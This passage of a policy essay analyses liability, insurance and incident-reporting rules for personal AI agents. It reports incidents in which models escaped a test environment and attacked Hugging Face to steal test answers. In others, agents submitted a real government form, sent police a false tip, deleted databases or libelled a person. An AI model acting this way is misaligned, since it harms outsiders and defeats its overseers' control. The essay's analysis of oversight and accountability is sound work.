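A negligence rule works slightly better here, as Shavell found in his general model, because taking care frees the user from liability instead of just making it less likely. She would keep the step on if she could pay more than $2,125 in damages. If she could pay only $2,000, she would still switch it off, but doing so would save her only $2.50 a year.

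She is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. With the step off, insurance that fully covers third parties would cost at least $200 a year, the average loss they suffer. Without insurance, she would pay an average of only $40 a year in damages, so most of her premium would cover losses she would not otherwise have to pay for.

### Comparing users, developers and insurers

The developer could be made to pay instead of the user. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) examines this choice for products such as guns, cars and lawnmowers. It concludes that the law should hold only consumers liable when they can pay for all the harm they cause. Consumers will then use the product carefully and pay extra for worthwhile safety features, so manufacturers will supply them.

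In Hay and Spier's basic model, when consumers can't pay in full, the best rule is to make them pay what they can and the manufacturer pay the rest. In the example, the user would pay the first $2,000 and the developer the remaining $8,000. The confirmation step would then save the developer $120 a year in expected damages. The user would still gain $12.50 by switching it off, but the developer could make it compulsory, or charge at least $120 a year for a version without it, which the user wouldn't buy to save $12.50.

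Making the developer pay the whole $10,000 would also work, but it would give the user more reason to bypass the step, because switching it off would save her $42.50. If the developer's terms include an indemnity, she reimburses the developer for the first $2,000, and the result is much the same as under Hay and Spier's rule.

Compulsory insurance makes the user pay for the risk in advance. If the insurer can check her settings, it can charge $50 a year with the step on and $200 with it off, and the $150 discount gives her ample reason to keep it on. If the insurer can't check, she pays the same premium either way, and the step again saves her only $7.50. Insurance can then make matters worse, because a user with $5,000 to lose would keep the step on without insurance but switch it off with full cover.

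The table compares these arrangements under strict liability. It assumes that the developer can pay in full and that the insurance covers the whole third-party loss.

| Who is liable | Yearly saving from the step | Result | Third parties receive after a $10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | User: $7.50 | Off | $0 |
| User, who can pay in full | User: $157.50 | On | $10,000 |
| User, who can pay $2,000 | User: $37.50 | Off | $2,000 |
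| Developer | Developer: $150; user: $7.50 | On, if the developer can enforce it | $10,000 |
| User up to $2,000, developer for the rest | Developer: $120; user: $37.50 | On, if the developer can enforce it | $10,000 |
| User with compulsory insurance, settings visible to insurer | User: $157.50, including a lower premium | On | $10,000 |
| User with compulsory insurance, settings hidden from insurer | User: $7.50 | Off | $10,000 |

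The best liability rule depends on who has money and control. Shavell makes this point about vicarious liability with two examples. A homeowner who hires a national pest-control firm has less money than the firm and can't judge its work. A large construction company that hires a family plumbing business has more money than the plumbers and can supervise them. Someone who subscribes to a large company's agent is like the homeowner, while a corporation that deploys a hobbyist's free software is more like the construction company.

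For hosted agents, sharing liability between the user and the developer looks like the best option, because the developer can usually afford the damages and can keep the confirmation step in place. The case is weaker for open-source software. Volunteer developers don't charge for it, so they can't raise prices to cover damages, and they can't stop anyone from removing the confirmation step. They may also be no more able to pay than the user.

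#### Where these rules backfire

Hay and Spier found that making manufacturers cover damages their customers can't pay can do more harm than good when customers differ. Suppose two users can't pay any damages. One has an agent sort newsletters, which causes others an average loss of $10 a year, and would pay up to $60 a year above the current price. The other has an agent send thousands of sales messages, which causes $390 in losses, and would pay up to $1,000 extra. If the developer can't tell them apart, it must raise the price for both by the average loss, $200. The newsletter user then leaves, losing a $60 benefit that caused only $10 in harm, while the heavy sender stays.

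Unlike gun manufacturers, the company behind a hosted agent can often observe how customers use its product, so it could charge by the number of messages sent or by the permissions a user grants. That would keep more of the careful users, but users would lose some privacy.

Shavell (2005) notes that compulsory insurance can also exclude people whose activity does more good than harm, because some of them can't afford the premium. A rule that users must own at least $10,000 would be even cruder, since it would bar a student who owns less than that and whose agent only sorts mail.

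Haykel discusses another option, a no-fault scheme that compensates victims without deciding who was to blame. It could help someone like Shambaugh, who would otherwise have to identify an anonymous user. But if every user paid the same fee, the confirmation step would still save our user only $7.50, so the scheme would need to charge more for agents that act without approval.

### What liability can cost

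Agents also benefit people other than their users. A plumber gets a quick answer about a booking, and a colleague doesn't have to ask twice for a document. Liability makes users pay for the harm but doesn't reward them for these benefits.

This could reverse the conclusion about the user who values her agent at $80 a year. If it also saves her contacts $40 worth of time, its benefits total $120, more than its total cost of $102.50. Strict liability would still lead her to give it up, but under negligence she would keep both the agent and the confirmation step. A rule that charges for every harm can therefore discourage use too much when the benefits to others are large. Contacts would still have reason to object to bearing the losses, since the person who gets the quick reply may not be the one who loses $10,000.

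Precautions can also cost more than they save. At $50 a year, the confirmation step is worthwhile only if the third parties' loss would exceed about $2,833. If the worst an agent could do is send Chris Boyd's contacts some silly texts, the loss would be smaller than that, and a free limit on the number of messages would be a better precaution.

Shavell shows that people who can't predict what a court will call careful usually take more care than they should, as when doctors order redundant tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. A developer unsure of the legal standard might make an agent ask permission for everything, which would bring back the problem of users approving requests without reading them.

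### What insurers cover

Since January 2026, business insurers in the United States have had standard wording for refusing AI claims. It comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the analytics company Verisk that writes policy forms many insurers use. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' association Big "I", describes three optional exclusions. Form CG 40 47 applies to general liability policies and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Form CG 35 08 applies to product liability policies and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

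Insurance Services Office (ISO)'s *Exclusion* (2025), the text of form CG 40 48, excludes any personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", which would include the language model inside an agent. If a small firm's agent libelled a competitor, an insurer using the form would have good reason to refuse the claim. ISO's products form, also titled *Exclusion* (2025), could leave an agent's developer without cover when a mistake injures someone.

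Some insurers have gone further. Big "I" quotes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley that applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, it could exclude a claim even when the AI belonged to someone other than the policyholder.

It's unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" them, and *What construction companies should know*, from the broker Gallagher, describes CG 40 47 as beginning to appear. The co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately, but he had a commercial interest in saying so.

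An insurance exclusion can leave a business unable to pay third parties it could otherwise have compensated. It may also make a wealthier business more careful, because its own money is now at risk. The exclusion makes no difference to many financial losses, since general liability policies mainly cover injuries and property damage. The caterer who threw away $3,000 of food after an agent cancelled a party would probably have had trouble claiming on such a policy even before 2026.

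#### Cover for agents

Insurers used to cover many AI losses without mentioning AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, they are now covering these losses explicitly or, more often, excluding them. Specialist AI policies cover some harm to third parties. Big "I" reports that Testudo's policy covers third parties' financial losses from AI errors, as well as defamation, injury, property damage and the disclosure of private data. The policy is for companies that use other firms' AI systems. Testudo doesn't yet insure the developers of those systems. Munich Re and Armilla also offer AI insurance.

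ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, has bought a policy for liabilities that its agents cause. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities*, the policy covers invented information, unauthorised actions and privacy problems, and relies on a certification called AIUC-1 that checks agents' safety and security. Certification is a practical response to Shavell's concern about insurers that can't observe how much care policyholders take, but it shows more about how a company built an agent than about which settings a customer later changed.

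Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that cyber insurers are also confirming cover for AI. It gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a software company's databases and backups in nine seconds in April 2026. No attacker was involved, which shows why a business would want its policy to mention AI mistakes as well as hacking.

This cover is hard to price. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li gives the view of an actuary at the insurer Amerisure. He regards it as settled that agents' acts are attributable to their owners, and thinks the unsolved problem is what to charge. His view of attribution is too simple for negligence claims. One of his hypothetical agents misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. In a real case, an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's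 AI laboratory, and it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Li attributes the difficulty to thin records and to behaviour that can vary even when the instructions don't. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* adds that insurers have little history of AI claims to work from. An insurer in our example would need to know the 2% and the 0.5%, which it would currently have to guess.

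#### Household policies

A private user is more likely to have household insurance than any of these products. According to Fortune's *Personal liability insurance explained*, the liability part of a home or renter's policy covers injuries and property damage that household members cause to people outside the household. It generally excludes libel, slander, intentional acts and business-related claims.

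The ISO exclusions amend business policies, so they don't change this cover. If a daughter's agent cancels her father's nursing visits and he ends up in hospital, her policy might pay, provided he lives elsewhere and the insurer accepts the mistake as an accident. It probably wouldn't pay the caterer, whose loss was purely financial, or someone the agent libelled. Some insurers sell libel cover as an extra, but a user would have to check whether it applies to posts written by software.

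Household insurance therefore covers harms that personal agents seldom cause, but not most of the harms they have caused so far. The specialist AI policies come closer to covering those, but insurers designed them for businesses. A legislature could not sensibly require private users to insure their agents until someone offered them a policy that covered a mistaken promise or a false accusation.

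## Learning from incidents or acting before them

To set a premium for a personal agent, an insurer needs to know how often such agents harm outsiders. The obvious way to find out is to let people run agents and count the accidents, which is also how engineers find faults. But some of those accidents harm people such as Scott Shambaugh, who never agreed to take part. The alternative is to require precautions before anyone has measured the danger.

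### The case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked "trial without error", a rule that lets nobody try something new until they have shown that it won't cause harm. Nobody can show that, he argued, because people discover many dangers only by running into them. A society with such a rule would avoid some accidents but stop learning how to prevent others.

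Wildavsky also thought that benefits and dangers usually come from the same things. A regulator who delays a new drug protects the few patients it would harm but leaves the others untreated. Losses from delay are easy to overlook because they produce no incident to report. If regulators held back personal agents for a year, for example, someone whose arthritis makes typing painful would have to keep typing for that year.

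Early failures can also do less harm than later ones. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, who thinks it's good that hobbyists got OpenClaw first. He expects their experience to teach people a lot about such systems before large businesses try them. A company that connects an agent to its payroll can then avoid mistakes that hobbyists have already made.

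Developers have made similar arguments. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said the best way to handle the challenges of releasing AI was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". OpenClaw's early documentation called the software both an experiment and a product. When its creator, Peter Steinberger, announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, he wrote that he wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", and that this would take much more thought about safety. Under that plan, the general public would get a version improved after experts' early mistakes.

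Wildavsky thought prevention, rather than trial and error, made sense when people can predict a danger well and already know a safe remedy. Some agent failures now meet both conditions. For example, Chris Boyd's agent flooded his contacts with messages, and that one incident was enough to show that a limit on messages would help.

### The case for acting first

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, is stronger because it also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

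For agents, the weak version would let a legislature require message limits before anyone had reliable accident rates. The strong version would require a developer to show that an agent was safe for third parties before releasing it.

Precaution makes most sense when nobody can undo the harm, as when someone has read another person's medical details, rather than when a shop can take back unwanted lamps. Wildavsky's point about small early errors is also weaker for software, because the errors may not stay small. If millions of agents share the same default setting, a single bad update can cause the same mistake everywhere before the first complaint arrives.

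Doctors who test a drug must tell volunteers about its risks and let them leave. The researchers who attacked the agents in *Agents of Chaos* had also volunteered. A personal agent's user is like those volunteers, but the people in her address book never consented to take part and can't withdraw. Ben Seri of Zafran Security told Goldman that users should experiment as if they were handling explosives in a chemistry lab. That is sensible advice, but a lab's walls protect the neighbours from most explosions, while an agent connected to an inbox is meant to reach people outside.

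The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the main objection to the strong precautionary principle, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions create risks of their own, so a rule against taking unproven risks would forbid the precautions too. If a government banned agents from sending email without approval, some urgent messages would be late because the user was asleep. People would also go back to writing every message themselves, and they sometimes send messages to the wrong address as well. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because its supporters notice some risks and ignore others. He accepts the weak version and supports extra caution against catastrophes.

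His objection shows that both choices have costs, but it doesn't settle who should bear them. Suppose 10,000 users want a feature that lets their agents post in public, worth $10 a month to each user. The developer can release it to everyone now, or try it on 500 users for three months first. The trial would cost the other 9,500 users $285,000 in lost benefits. Let p be the chance that the feature has a hidden fault costing outsiders $200 per user over those three months, and assume the trial would reveal the fault.

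expected loss that the trial spares outsiders = 9,500 × $200 × p = $1.9 million × p

The trial is worth its cost if p is above 15%. If p is 10%, immediate release looks better, because users gain $285,000 and outsiders lose an average of $190,000. But the outsiders could fairly object that they are bearing losses for somebody else's gain. Users could compensate them and still come out $95,000 ahead, but this would answer most of the objection only if users had to do so.

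### What learning requires

Wildavsky's argument works best when the person who makes a mistake finds out about it, suffers from it, and can change what they do next. With a personal agent, these roles often fall to different people. A contact gets the strange message, the user has the logs, and the developer can change the software.

Learning from incidents is fair to third parties only under certain conditions. The harm must be limited and preferably reversible, or it may outweigh the value of the lesson. Someone must notice the harm and trace it to a user, because the instructions and settings that explain it may exist only on that user's computer. Someone who can fix the cause must then hear about the harm. The injured person should also receive compensation, partly because a developer who never pays for a fault has less reason to fix it.

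| Incident | Bounded and reversible? | Noticed? | Traced to a user? | Reached someone who could fix it? | Compensated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd's flood of messages | Small harm, but irreversible | Yes | Yes | Yes; Boyd wrote his own patches and Steinberger heard of it from Bloomberg | None reported |
| Sponsorship promise in Davos | Largely, as far as anyone has reported | Yes | Yes | Probably; the product's founder discussed remedies with the press | None reported for the Swiss side |
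| Attack on Shambaugh | No; the post was public and stayed online | Yes, by its target | Only to an anonymous person | Partly; the story became famous, but the user acted late | No, only a conditional apology |
| Emails that the agent Ash disclosed | Irreversible, but inside an experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes; the researchers published the results | Hardly needed, since the testers had volunteered |

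The experiment meets the conditions best because its designers kept logs and used testers who had agreed to take part. None of the three press cases meets every condition, and none includes compensation for the outsiders. People still learned from these cases, and thousands of developers now know what happened to Shambaugh, but he lost hours to the incident.

The "noticed" column also overstates how often people notice incidents, because the table can't include incidents that nobody noticed. For example, a contact who gets an odd email may attribute it to the user's mood rather than to an agent.

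Developers also hear more from users than from outsiders. Users who are tired of approval prompts know where to complain, but a stranger who gets a rude message probably doesn't know which software wrote it. User complaints could explain why OpenClaw's later instruction file lets agents send requested messages without asking for approval, though the maintainers may have had other reasons. Even if the stranger did complain, a plain mistake by the agent might not count as a security flaw under the project's rules.

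### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A large AI company should find it easier than a hobbyist to meet these conditions. An incident in July 2026 showed how well one such company met them. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI announced the following Tuesday that two of its models were responsible. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model that OpenAI called "even more capable".

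OpenAI was testing models in what it thought was a closed environment. According to Fortune (2026), the models got out and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, taking "tens of thousands of automated actions". Ingram notes in *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* that the models had reached the internet a significant time before anyone realised.

OpenAI was running the models itself in this case, so no user had accepted a disclaimer and none had to be found. The company had records, experts and good reason to investigate, and it promised a technical report in a statement to Fortune (2026). But it didn't notice the attack in time to stop it, and the victim went public first.

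Compensation was a matter for negotiation. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them. Hugging Face could at least get a meeting with OpenAI's executives, but one of Boyd's contacts would have had much less bargaining power.

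Marcus argues in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the intrusion was part of a pattern of meeting AI's problems with "afterthought, rather than forethought". A follower of Wildavsky could reply that the attack exposed weaknesses at both companies before something worse happened. Both readings are plausible, but the second depends on other companies being able to learn the same lesson, so Delangue's request for details matters as much as the $100 million.

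Later disclosures showed slow detection at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It did this 20 times across May and August. In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so detectives could have spent two months pursuing the tip.

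### Liability or new rules

The Trump administration has favored making companies pay for harm over writing new safety rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety comes from making sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law. According to Eastland, President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

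This position fits trial and error well because liability doesn't require officials to predict which mistakes agents will make, and it gives developers a reason to learn from the mistakes that happen. It can also provide the missing compensation. But it works only if somebody is liable, and Gabriel Weil warns that no one may be, because American hacking law requires intent. That is a serious problem for Bessent and Sacks. Without liability or a rule, the victim bears the loss and the developer risks only its reputation.

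A Senate subcommittee took up that gap on 30 September. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the law professor Paul Ohm called the Hugging Face attack a "concrete example" of agents exposing gaps in the law. He suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute for losses from an agent's cyberattack. He also proposed strict liability, but only for serious physical injury or death connected with such an incident, so it would not cover the harm to Hugging Face or to a maintainer whom an agent insults.

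Two other witnesses wanted action before anyone sues. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who said about 1,000 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, asked Congress to make companies disclose their incident logs to third parties. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout development. Kokotajlo's proposal would help people learn from failures, and Hobbhahn's might catch some failures before they affect anyone. Neither proposal would do much about an agent that a hobbyist builds at home from parts that passed every test.

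The bills then before Congress would fill some of the gaps in liability, and the administration took a small step towards rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosures, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy the harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the full statement, which calls this "not optional". The statement also tells Anthropic to help "any harmed Americans", so it recognises third parties. But Curi and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify a penalty for companies that don't disclose incidents.

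Federal agencies followed within days with detailed voluntary guidance. Hoefer explains that it covers the training and evaluation of advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also creates a way to share near misses, which offer lessons without anyone getting hurt. But the guidance doesn't cover the stage when an ordinary user connects an agent to her inbox, and events that start with a prompt injection don't count as control incidents.

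#### Candour and compensation

Hoefer also identifies a conflict between reporting and liability. A frank report includes what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers already knew. That information can help other developers prevent the next incident, but a victim's lawyer can also use it to win a case. A company that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to write less down.

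By November, the task force seemed to be looking for ways around this. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes a 12 November discussion about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a weaker source from a software vendor's website, claims that the task force also urged agencies to provide 12 months of limited regulatory liability to AI companies that report critical incidents.

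Aviation already has a system that encourages people to report incidents. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the American aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or take away an injured passenger's right to sue. The same limits seem right for AI. Waiving a government fine does little harm to outsiders and may produce better reports, but if victims' compensation were waived too, they would have to bear their own losses while everyone else benefited from the lessons.

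### Who has to report

California's SB 53 makes some reporting compulsory. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the "evidence dilemma" behind the law, in which legislators who act early may lock in bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence for later laws. The European Union's AI Act has a reporting duty with a similar purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) calls it an early-warning system for harmful patterns.

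The table sets the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) beside the EU AI Act's *Article 73*.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What they must report | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or stealing a model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights |
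| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident |
| Faster deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

California counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Even the Hugging Face intrusion might not be reportable, since it apparently injured nobody. It would probably qualify only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

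Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires hobbyists to report what an ordinary personal agent does. OpenClaw's developers haven't trained a frontier model, so SB 53 imposes no duty on them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that people who use AI for purely personal activities have no obligations under the Act. The Act also exempts most free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk. An agent that sorts job applicants could be high-risk, but one that answers its owner's email normally isn't. EU lawmakers have also delayed the high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to ITPro.

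The company behind the agent's model might still have to report. Suppose an agent running on a frontier model misreads an email and cancels a man's nursing visits, and he ends up in hospital. SB 53 covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but it doesn't define loss of control, and a misread email may not count. The EU Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Under either law, the provider can only report an incident it knows about, and the man's family might blame the nursing service and never mention the software.

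Members of the public can file reports under SB 53, but the state office that receives them is required to review only those from frontier developers. Anyone can also submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, but developers don't have to read it. A simpler improvement would be to include an address for complaints in each agent's messages. Strangers could then reach someone able to fix the fault, even if they didn't know what OpenClaw is.

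### Rules that depend on who can be harmed

Trial and error is easy to defend when the only person at risk has chosen to take part, so a sensible rule could allow it in those cases and require precautions when other people are at risk. A user could let an agent reorganise her music, draft letters or test a budget without asking anyone's permission. She would have to confirm before the agent sent a first message to a stranger, published a post about a named person or cancelled somebody's service. The rule would also cap payments and require messages to disclose that software wrote them. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would similarly make developers build in confirmation for high-risk acts.

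An agent with harmless instructions can still put people other than its user at risk. An agent that only reads email handles other people's secrets, as Ash's disclosures showed, and someone who hijacks an agent with full control of a computer can use it to attack others. The risk falls only on the user when the agent has neither access to other people's data nor an open route to the outside world. Far fewer agents meet that condition than have harmless instructions.

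The precautions also have to match the way the harm happens. A spending cap wouldn't have prevented the Davos incident, because Sebastian Heyneman's agent promised money in a text message but didn't spend any. The rule would have to cover commitments as well as payments. A label wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, who already knew that an AI agent had written the attack and needed a way to reach the person behind it.

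European law already contains part of the identification rule. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it's obvious. The Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to systems covered by that article. It's less clear how the duty applies to a free project, since the Act defines placing a system on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity.

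#### Approval fatigue

There is good evidence that people stop reading frequent prompts. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings and found that Chrome users clicked past about 70% of those about a website's security certificate. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, though some of those alerts were wrong or irrelevant.

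But Akhawe and Felt also found that Firefox users clicked past only a third of the certificate warnings and 7% of the warnings about malicious software. The two browsers had different users, so the design of the warnings may not explain the whole gap. Still, people don't ignore every warning, and they are more likely to heed a rare, specific one than a constant, vague one.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's programming agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to watch it and step in rather than approve each step. That works for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but stepping in doesn't help once the agent has sent an email.

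The same research suggests that a narrow confirmation rule would be bearable. About 0.8% of the actions Anthropic examined appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a week would ask for confirmation about four times. The number would be higher for personal agents, which send more messages than programming agents do, but even at ten times the rate the user would see about six prompts a day.

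#### Lost usefulness

Waiting for approval can still spoil a task. An agent bargaining with car dealers overnight would have to stop at the first offer until its owner woke up. She could reduce the problem by approving a plan in advance, such as letting the agent negotiate with five named dealers but not accept a price. The dealers would still be negotiating with software, but it couldn't agree to an unauthorised sale that later fell through.

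Identification also has a drawback. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When a chatbot revealed at the start that it wasn't human, purchases fell by almost 80%. An agent that identifies itself may likewise get fewer replies and worse deals than one that passes for its user. But part of that loss comes from people declining to take part in the trial, for example by hanging up, and they couldn't make that choice if the agent concealed what it was.

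Someone who runs open-source software at home can delete these limits, so nobody can force them on her. Developers can still switch the limits on by default, and platforms can refuse agents that don't identify themselves. She would then have to delete a limit deliberately, and an injured third party could use that as evidence against her.
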